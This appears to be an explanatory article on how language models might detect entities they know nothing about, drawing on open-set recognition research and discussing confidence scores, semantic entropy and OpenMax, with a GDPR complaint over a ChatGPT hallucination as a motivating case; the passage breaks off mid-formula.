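# Teaching language models to recognize entities they have never learned about

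## What it means for an entity to be unknown to a model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers questions using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. Researchers use the word "entities" for named things such as people, places, organizations and works. The training text covers some entities in depth, mentions others once or twice, and leaves most out. An entity is unknown to a model if the model learned no usable facts about it, because it is real but rare, too recent, or made up. When a user asks about an unknown entity, the model can decline to answer for lack of knowledge, which is called abstention. Often it hallucinates instead, giving a specific answer that nothing in its training or the conversation supports.

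Computer vision researchers faced a similar problem earlier. An image classifier with a fixed list of categories assigns every picture to one of them, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list. Research on classifiers that can reject such pictures, called open-set recognition, has produced scores, training methods and tests since the early 2010s. A language model has no list of entities, so it is unclear how much of that work applies.

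noyb (2025), a privacy organization in Vienna, brought one well-documented hallucination to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March of that year. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim with no public role and no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a prison sentence of 21 years. None of this had happened. But Holmen does live with three sons, his hometown was right, and according to noyb the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. It is hard to say what these hits mean. The model may have absorbed some scrap of text about him, or it may have guessed: Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a fair bet for a Norwegian name. Holmen himself feared that readers would believe the story, since some people think "there is no smoke without fire",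 as he put it in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

noyb argued that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had violated the accuracy principle of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It also conceded that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, might be less likely to repeat the story. The case has no outcome yet. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case page, and in October 2026 Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, still placed the complaint there.

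### The open-set problem

A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed set of classes, which Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, write as $C = \{L_1, \dots, L_M\}$. It always outputs one of those $M$ labels, even for an input that belongs to none of the classes. Closed-set testing does not reveal this problem, because every test input belongs to one of the $M$ classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give examples from a network trained on the thousand ImageNet categories, which labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball and a fish from outside its categories as a hammerhead shark. The last step in such a network is the softmax function, which turns the raw score of each class (its logit) into a probability, and these probabilities sum to one over the known classes. No probability is left for "none of these",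 and the network can be very confident in a wrong label.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. In their setting the training data covers only some of the classes that will turn up later, and the classifier must either name a known class or label the input as unknown. They measure how far a task departs from the closed case by its openness:

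$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the training, target and testing sets each contain the same ten classes, openness is zero. If testing instead includes 90 classes, openness is $1 - \sqrt{20/100}$, or about 55 percent. Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100 percent for almost any unconstrained real-world task.

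Their running example is a dog detector trained on dogs, frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates the dogs from the other animals with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both groups. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier labels it a dog. This error occurs because the boundary, although it correctly separates the training animals, also assigns the label "dog" to a huge region with no training examples.

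Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from all known examples open space, and the danger of assigning it to a known class open space risk. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognizes input $x$ as the class of interest and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the training examples of the class and the open space $O$ that the classifier labels as belonging to it. Then

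$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. If the classifier gives that label to a region of area 100, and only 5 of that area is near the training dogs, the risk is 0.95. A flat boundary makes the risk higher. Suppose the known data fills a ball of radius $r$ and the larger ball has radius $R$. In $d$ dimensions the risk is roughly $1 - (r/R)^d$. For $R = 10r$, that is 0.99 in two dimensions and practically 1 in the hundreds of dimensions of typical image data.

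Low open space risk is not enough, since a classifier that rejects everything has none. The definition therefore asks for the function $f$ that minimizes a sum:

$$\arg\min_f \; \{\, R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \,\}$$

Here $R_E$ is the ordinary error on the training data, and $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of that error relative to the open-space term. Scheirer and colleagues' solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the region labeled "dog" is a slab instead of half of all space. Mahdavi and Carvalho object that this region is still unbounded.

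As Bendale and Boult point out, the definition also doesn't specify how to measure "far", or in which space. Two pictures can differ in most of their pixels and show the same shark, so Bendale and Boult instead compared the patterns of activity that pictures produce near the network's last layer. They also distinguished two reasons for rejecting an input. A classifier may be uncertain between two sharks it has learned, and a rule that rejects uncertain answers will catch that. A picture of rocks belongs to no class it has learned, but the classifier may still be confident in its answer. Likewise, a language model can be uncertain between two birth years for a person it has learned about, or confidently give a birth year for a person it hasn't.

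### Related names for related problems

Several fields study inputs that differ from the training data, and their terms overlap. Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Novelty detection aims to identify inputs that belong to no training class, without having to classify the rest. Open-set recognition requires both rejecting inputs from unknown classes and correctly classifying those from known classes. Usage varies between papers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) allows novelty detection to have any number of known classes.

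For ordinary classification, Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as the same problem studied under different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. Out-of-distribution researchers usually treat a whole dataset as known and draw the unknowns from other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. Open-set researchers discourage extra training data from outside the known classes because they want a theoretical guarantee that bounds open space risk. Out-of-distribution researchers allow such data and also study tasks other than classification. A follow-up survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), identifies the benchmark setup as the main difference.

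Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a raccoon when the model was trained on dogs. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, such as a charcoal drawing of a dog when the model was trained on photographs. Wang and colleagues associate open-set recognition with semantic shift and out-of-distribution detection with covariate shift, whereas Yang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the main concern of both fields. When Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other, so the field a method comes from may not matter much in practice.

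For a language model, a question about a famous person that is badly spelled or written in an unusual language is closer to a covariate shift, and the model should still answer it. A name the model has never learned about is closer to a semantic shift, so open-set recognition is the better starting point for unknown entities.

### How a language model answers, and why it has no list of names

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software first splits the question into tokens and gives each one a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates each token's vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for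 every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks either the most probable token or a weighted random one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

Holmen's case shows how this can go wrong. ChatGPT's answer began by describing him as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event". After those words, a plausible continuation had to supply a tragic event, then victims, a date and a verdict. Every token was likely given the ones before it, and the procedure never required a fact about Holmen.

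*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traces how two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 recall facts they have learned. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, first gather the pieces of a name into the hidden state at its last token, which for "LeBron James" is the end of "James". Later heads extract attributes such as a birthplace from that hidden state and move them to the end of the text, where the model predicts the answer. If the model has no stored attributes for a name, these heads have little useful information to extract, but the last layer still produces a probability for every possible next token.

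A database that holds no row for a name returns an empty result. A language model has no lookup step that can fail this way. Users can spell any name with its tokens, and its facts are stored in billions of numerical weights that no one can search by name. In this respect it resembles the closed-set classifier, which always has a most likely class. Unlike the classifier, it doesn't need a new output category to produce "I don't know", because the phrase consists of ordinary words, but training must make those words likely in the right places.

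*PhantomBench* (2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. The models could often tell that a thing did not exist when asked whether it existed, but they did worse on questions about its other attributes, and none abstained reliably. Even without a list of the entities they know, models seem to have some of the information they need to abstain, though they do not always use it when asked an ordinary question.

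The lack of a list also makes "unknown" hard to define for an experiment. Ferrando and colleagues defined it by the models' behaviour. They asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded everything in between. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute of something it knows nothing about, or know an entity but miss the attributes they asked for. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) instead defines unknown names as those that do not occur in the training text, and uses a search tool to find them. This removes lucky guesses from the definition, but a name can occur in the text many times without the model retaining anything about it. The behavioural definition is noisy but more relevant, because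 a model's answer depends on whether it has usable facts about the entity.

Many facts are unknown to models, whichever way one counts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on individual facts in several languages and found that 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown to each model in each language. The share depends on how obscure the facts are. Different model families lacked largely the same facts. Of the facts unknown to at least one of two models, 75 to 91 percent were unknown to both.

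### Four cases

A question can meet a model's knowledge in four ways.

- A known entity and a known fact. "When was LeBron James born?" The model has learned about the basketball player and has his birth date.
- A known entity and an unknown fact. "Who was LeBron James's first dentist?" The model has learned a great deal about him, but almost certainly not this.
- A real but rare entity. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", put to a model trained before the complaint made news. True answers exist, and the model has few or none of them.
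- An invented entity. "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" Ferrando and colleagues used this name for a basketball player who does not exist, so no birth date can be right.

Rare and invented entities both resemble an unknown class. The name is new to the model, as the raccoon was to the dog detector, and anything specific the model says about the entity is a guess. The difference matters to the person asking, because a web search can settle who Holmen is, whereas the right reply about Wilson Brown is that there seems to be no such player. But a model without a search tool has little basis for telling the two kinds apart. *PhantomBench* supports treating them together, since it found that models' abstention on invented concepts served as a proxy for their behaviour on rare ones. This helps researchers, who can make up as many names as they like.

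The dentist question does not fit the scheme because its subject is clearly a known entity. A detector that checks only whether the name is familiar will not flag the question. In a classifier's terms, the input belongs to a known class, and the missing detail is something the classifier was never meant to output.

The analogy with the raccoon is loose even for rare and invented entities, because a raccoon looks different from a dog, while "Wilson Brown" combines two common names and resembles the names of hundreds of real athletes. An unknown entity can also become known. Holmen's name has since appeared in several countries' press, and a model trained on that coverage may have learned about him, though mainly as the man in this story.

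### Measuring detection on ten questions

Most methods for detecting unknown entities compute a detection score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a model gets ten questions, each asking where a person was born, and a method gives a higher score the more the person seems unknown to the model. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Person in the question | Status for the model | Detection score |
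|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | known | 0.05 |
| LeBron James | known | 0.10 |
| Frida Kahlo | known | 0.20 |
| Roald Amundsen | known | 0.30 |
| An invented novelist with a common name | unknown | 0.40 |
| Emmy Noether | known | 0.45 |
| The mayor of a small village | unknown | 0.60 |
| A minor nineteenth-century painter | known | 0.70 |
| Wilson Brown, the invented player | unknown | 0.80 |
| A singer who released a first song last month | unknown | 0.90 |

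With the threshold at 0.5, the system abstains on the four people who score above it. Three of them are unknown to the model. The fourth, the painter, is a false alarm, meaning a known input that the detector labels unknown. If the model could have given his birthplace correctly, this is also a case of over-abstention. The system answers the other six questions, so its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60 percent. One of those answers, about the invented novelist, is a hallucination. Raising the threshold can prevent false alarms but allow more hallucinations, and lowering it can do the opposite.

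| Threshold | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Coverage | Answers about unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 80% | 2 |

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unknown entities caught against the share of known entities wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unknown entity scores higher than a random known one. In the example there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one unknown and one known person. The singer and Wilson Brown outscore all six known people, the mayor outscores five and the novelist four, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect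 ranking gives 1. In many papers on classifiers a high score means "known" instead, and reversing the ranking gives the same AUROC.

The simplest score that Wang and colleagues tested on image classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.93 when the unknown images came from other datasets, and 0.89 when they came from held-out classes, as in open-set benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of those benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.80.

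A detector with a good AUROC can still work poorly in practice, because AUROC does not depend on how common unknown entities are. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 questions are about unknown people, and the detector keeps the detection and false-alarm rates it had at the threshold of 0.5. It would catch seven or eight of the 10 and wrongly flag about 165 of the 990 questions about known people. More than nine in ten of its abstentions would be mistakes.

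## Scoring by output confidence, and why it misleads

The easiest detection score to compute is the probability a classifier gives to its own answer, called the maximum softmax probability. If it is 99 percent, the input's class was probably in the training data, and if it is 40 percent, the class may not have been. The score needs no extra computation because the network already produces it, and it is still the baseline that new methods have to beat. But many inputs from unknown classes also get high values, partly because of the softmax formula.

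### What softmax leaves out

For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model classifies pictures as dogs, frogs or birds. One picture produces the logits (8, 2, 1) and another produces (3, −3, −4). For the first, the probability of "dog" is $e^8 / (e^8 + e^2 + e^1)$, or 0.997. For the second it is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^{-3} + e^{-4})$, which is also 0.997.

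The two results agree because the second set of logits is the first set minus 5. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-c}$, which cancels, so only the differences between logits affect the result. The second picture matched "dog" much less well than the first did, but its match to the other two classes fell by the same amount, so the probability stayed the same. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2021) explains that softmax measures how likely a known class is compared with the other known classes.

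Their remedy is to give each class its own yes-or-no output, computed with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, which depends only on that class's logit. An input can then score low on every class. Jang and Kim trained networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and found that sigmoid outputs gave the digits 6 to 9 lower confidence than softmax did. Using sigmoid outputs requires training the network differently, though, and most researchers have looked for scores that work on a classifier they already have.

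### Maximum logit and energy

One such score is the largest logit itself, before softmax. It is 8 for the first picture and 3 for the second, so a threshold of 5 accepts one and rejects the other. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits, called the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Known inputs should have low energy, so the usual score is $-E(x)$, with high values meaning "known". It is 8.003 for the first picture and 3.003 for the second. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the scores relate:

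$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E(x)$$

Known inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy than unknown ones. The logarithm of softmax confidence is the sum of these two quantities, so much of the information in each cancels out.

The maximum logit and the energy score are nearly equal when one class dominates, but the energy score is higher when several classes have similarly high logits. Logits of (8, 8, 8) give a maximum logit of 8, an energy score of 9.1 and a softmax confidence of 0.33. Softmax confidence would reject this input as unknown, while the other two scores would accept it because it strongly resembles three known classes.

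Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a picture from those classes and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 51 percent of the unknowns, while the energy score wrongly accepted 33 percent. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks known images above unknown ones across all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets.

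The maximum logit's advantage over softmax confidence may grow with the number of classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), the two had nearly equal AUROCs on CIFAR-10 (0.902 and 0.901), but the maximum logit was more than ten points better on some large-scale tests. Wang and colleagues also found that scores that use the size of the logits or features are generally more reliable than others. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues agree that this holds for ordinary training in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), but they report that some methods of training on examples of the unknown make size a less reliable signal in large-scale tests.

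It is a little surprising that the overall level of the logits carries any information, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the standard training loss, $-\log p$ for the correct class. Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with how common an input is in the training data, but the loss alone cannot guarantee this.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, offer a more concrete explanation. A classifier computes each logit as the dot product of a feature vector from the previous layer and a weight vector for the class. Lengthening the feature vector spreads the logits apart, which lowers the loss on examples the network gets right and raises it on examples it gets wrong. Training therefore produces long feature vectors for easy examples and short ones for hard examples, and images from unknown classes tend to get short ones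 too. When Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, all images started with feature vectors of similar length, but the vectors for known classes grew much more during training than those for unknown classes.

### Confidence far from the training data

The worst case for all of these scores is a network that becomes arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in a common family of networks, those built from linear operations and ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

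Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many of them it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the steepest slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows with $\alpha$, and softmax turns that margin into a probability approaching 1. With two classes whose slopes are 0.5 and 0.3 and whose constants are zero, the probability of the leading class is 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. The maximum logit doesn't help here, since it rises from 5 to 25 over the same stretch and the input looks more and more "known".

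The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values cannot. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. On each of the four datasets they tried, at least 98.7 percent of these images still received more than 95 percent confidence. The limit on pixel values therefore gives little protection against inputs constructed this way, though how often such inputs occur naturally is a separate question.

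### Why softmax confidence is still a usable baseline

A detector can work even if all its scores are too high, as long as known inputs score higher than unknown ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established softmax confidence as a baseline for this reason. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned it to some digit with 91 percent confidence on average. That is far too high for noise, but real digits mostly scored higher still, and the AUROC was 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, it was 0.95.

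Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested text classifiers. A classifier of film reviews separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 of 20 online discussion groups, with the other five used as unknowns, and 0.61 for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs.

Hein and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this pattern, even though their theorem suggests the opposite. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own classes and 0.76 on images from a hundred other classes, for an AUROC of 0.86. But at the threshold that accepted 95 percent of the known images, the network also accepted 71.5 percent of the unknown ones.

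Vaze and colleagues asked what makes the baseline better or worse. They trained a small network with three methods on the standard open-set benchmarks, using five random divisions into known and unknown classes for each. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. They then tested networks of many designs, trained on the thousand ImageNet categories, on a thousand other categories. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Among the ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

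They then improved the baseline simply by training the classifier better, with more passes over the data, more varied image distortions and similar standard techniques. The results below are AUROCs in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| Softmax confidence, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
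| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 83.0 | 94.6 |

Better training accounts for about 14 of the nearly 16 points gained, and switching from softmax to the maximum logit accounts for less than two. The improved baseline matched or beat the more elaborate open-set methods of the time. Part of the gain only corrects an unfair comparison, because the first-row figures come from classifiers trained for only 30 passes over the data.

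Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. They argue that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and that better calibration should help to find a new class if low confidence indicates one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to that condition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Like Bendale and Boult, they distinguish doubt about which known label applies from doubt about whether any does. A classifier trained on cars and trucks learns features that separate the two, but training does not require it to learn features that would set a dog apart. If a dog happens to share the features of trucks, the classifier will confidently label it a truck. Since the logits are computed from the features, no score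 based on logits can recover a difference that the features do not contain. A confidence threshold will also reject ambiguous inputs from known classes, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a car or a truck.

The objection is compatible with the correlation, because a more accurate classifier, especially one with many classes, has usually learned more features, and some of those will also distinguish unknown inputs. But this is a side effect of the training, and it is weaker for unknowns that closely resemble known classes. In the ImageNet tests, choosing unknown categories similar to the known ones lowered the AUROC by five to six points, while raising the number of unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. The openness measure of Scheirer and colleagues counts classes but doesn't account for their similarity, which mattered more in these tests.

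### Next-token probability in a language model

A language model also ends in a softmax, over tokens instead of classes, so anyone with access to its probabilities can compute the same kind of score. But a token doesn't correspond to a single answer the way a class does. A classifier has one output for "dog", while a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Some questions also have far more plausible answers than others.

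A model asked "What sport did Wilson Brown play?" has no facts about him, because he is the invented player from the examples above. But there are only a few popular sports, and fewer likely ones for someone with an American-sounding name, so the model might give "basketball" a probability of 0.6 from general patterns alone. For his date of birth, thousands of days are plausible, and the best guess may get less than one percent. A threshold on token probability would accept the sport and reject the date, even though the model has no facts about either.

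Differences in wording also distort the score. Researchers often measure the spread of the next-token probabilities by their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose a model assigns all its probability to basketball as LeBron James's sport, but could begin its reply with "He" (0.45), "Basketball" (0.30) or "LeBron" (0.25), for an entropy of 1.07. For Wilson Brown it might begin with "He" (0.95) or "Wilson" (0.05), for an entropy of 0.20, with its uncertainty about the sport appearing only two words later. Scoring by the entropy of the first token would then wrongly pick out LeBron James as the unknown entity.

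The probability of the whole answer is also misleading, because it is the product of the token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, even if all the answers the model might have written say the same thing in different words. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but still mixes uncertainty about words like "the" and "was" with uncertainty about the fact.

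Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured how well such a score works for unknown names. He asked four open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to identify a given Polish athlete, writer, musician or city in one sentence. Of the 320 names, 240 were real, ranging from famous to very obscure, and 80 were invented. The entropy of the first token separated invented from real names with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.65, far below that of a probe on the hidden states.

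### Stated confidence

Another approach is to prompt the model to rate its confidence in its answer. The model first answers the user's question. A second instruction then requests the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct, and the software compares this number with a threshold. Both steps can share one prompt, which adds only a handful of tokens, or the second can be a separate short call. The method needs no access to logits or hidden states, so it works with any commercial chatbot. Because the number applies to the answer as a whole, it also avoids the problem of different wordings.

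However, the model generates this number the same way it generated the sport, one likely token after another, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often such answers are right unless training has done so. If a model writes 90 or 95 after nearly every answer, the scores are too similar for any threshold to separate the questions. The rating may also reflect how plausible the answer sounds, because the model's context already contains a fluent sentence about Wilson Brown's basketball career when it rates the answer.

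The models in *PhantomBench* did better on questions about existence than on questions about attributes, so asking "Is there a basketball player named Wilson Brown?" before asking about his career may work better than asking for a confidence rating afterwards. This requires a separate call for each name, and it cannot identify cases where the person is real but the model has learned only the name.

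### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by comparing meanings. The procedure has four steps.

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the answers can differ.
2. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The software computes the share $q_c$ of answers in each group $c$.
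4. The score is the entropy of these shares, $-\sum_c q_c \log q_c$.

Suppose five answers about Wilson Brown are "He played basketball", "Basketball", "Brown was a basketball player", "Baseball" and "He played American football". The first three mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, however different their wording, and five different sports would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples. A high score counts as a sign that the model does not know the answer.

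This method takes the most computation of those covered here. Brzezinka's version used five full answers plus a call to an outside model to group them, and it can't produce a score until the model has written its answers. The score also still depends partly on the question. If five replies to "What is Frida Kahlo known for?" mention her self-portraits, her use of folk art and her marriage to Diego Rivera, the outside model may put them in different groups even though they are all correct.

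Brzezinka tested semantic entropy in two ways. The middle column below gives the AUROC for telling invented names from real ones. The last column gives the AUROC, on real names only, for telling entities the model mostly described wrongly from those it mostly described correctly, as judged by a second model.

| Model | Invented or real name | Wrong or right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
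| PLLuM-12B | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.48 | 0.76 |

For two of the models, semantic entropy was no better than chance at spotting invented names. But this comparison is harsher than it looks, because most of the real names were obscure. Qwen3 was wrong about 98 percent of the real names, so it knew almost none of them, and a score that measures knowledge should not separate them from the invented ones. The last column is a closer test of whether the model knows the entity.

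Those figures are fairly good, but Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities, so its 0.81 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 0.95. Gemma was the only model that declined to answer, and the judge usually counted that as correct. Replies that all decline probably fall into one group and get a low entropy, so part of Gemma's 0.76 may reflect how often it declined rather than what it knew.

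### The same wrong answer every time

A model that doesn't know an answer can still make the same guess every time, and semantic entropy misses this because it assumes the guesses will vary. Sampling draws answers from the model's probabilities, which can be concentrated on a single wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked "What sport did the player Wilson Brown play?" and gives basketball a probability of 0.97, because the word "player" and the style of the name suggest it. The probability that five samples are all basketball is $0.97^5$, or 86 percent, and in that case the semantic entropy is zero.

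Taking more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same lopsided probabilities. Lowering the randomness makes things worse. With no randomness, the model picks the most probable token at every step and normally gives identical answers, whether or not it knows the entity. A model can also repeat an error it has learned, for example if many websites give the same wrong birthplace for a minor painter.

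The risk depends on the question, because a model can guess the same sport in every sample but will probably change its guess at an exact birth date. A system that checks whether a model has facts about a person might therefore do better to sample answers to a question with thousands of possible answers, even if the user asked about something else. This would require another round of sampling, and the system could abstain too often when the model knows a person's sport but not the birth date.

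### Which classifier findings apply

In language models, as in classifiers, a high output probability means that one candidate is well ahead of the others, which can happen whether or not the model has learned the relevant facts. A classifier that confidently labels rocks as a baseball and a language model that outputs "basketball" five times out of five fail in much the same way. Semantic entropy improves on token probability by comparing whole answers, but it still measures how candidates compare with one another.

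The maximum logit is less promising for language models than for classifiers. It helps with classifiers because the logit for "dog" reflects how well a picture matches a class the network has learned. In a language model, the logit for "basketball" reflects how well that word continues the sentence, so it can be high for any text about an American player. If the model encodes whether a name appeared in its training data, the answer's logits seem unlikely to reveal it.

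The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't apply directly to language models. Users can't scale up a token, attention layers are not piecewise linear, and most models rescale their hidden states at every layer. An invented name also consists of familiar tokens in a familiar kind of sentence, so it isn't far from the training data in the theorem's sense. It is more like the unknown categories in the hard ImageNet tests, which resembled the known ones and made every score do worse.

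Vaze and colleagues found that better knowledge brings better detection in classifiers, but it is still uncertain whether this holds for language models. Brzezinka's results are at least compatible with it. Of the four models, Bielik, which was developed for Polish, had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, at 84 percent, and semantic entropy also separated invented names from real ones best in this model. But four models are few, and the result may only mean that Bielik had learned more of the real names. A more capable model also has fewer unknown entities, and they are more obscure.

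## Scoring by distance from the training data

A classifier can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Distance scores are meant to detect such inputs by comparing them with the training data. Researchers record the numbers a trained network computes for known examples, then measure how far a new input's numbers are from them. An input that belongs to no known class should be far from the examples of every class, even if the classifier scores one class much higher than the others.

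### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an unknown class to a network without retraining it. It uses all of an image's logits, which they call the activation vector. A picture of a great white shark also gets high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for baseballs. A picture of rocks may get a high logit for "baseball" while its other 999 logits look nothing like those of a real baseball picture.

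The preparation has three steps.

1. Run the training images through the network, keep the ones it classifies correctly, and average their activation vectors within each class. The result for class $j$ is its mean activation vector, $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean of its class, and keep the 20 largest distances per class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with three parameters, to those 20 distances.

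The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory. As Mahdavi and Carvalho explain, if the largest of many independent values settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, whatever the original values looked like. The Weibull is one of them. The fitted curve gives the probability that an input at distance $d$ from the mean is an outlier for the class:

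$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

It is near 0 at distances that are normal for the class and near 1 beyond its edge.

For a new image, OpenMax takes the $\alpha$ classes with the highest logits ($\alpha = 10$ in the main experiments) and shrinks each logit according to how much of an outlier the image is for that class. The class ranked $i$ keeps the fraction

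$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i(d_i)$$

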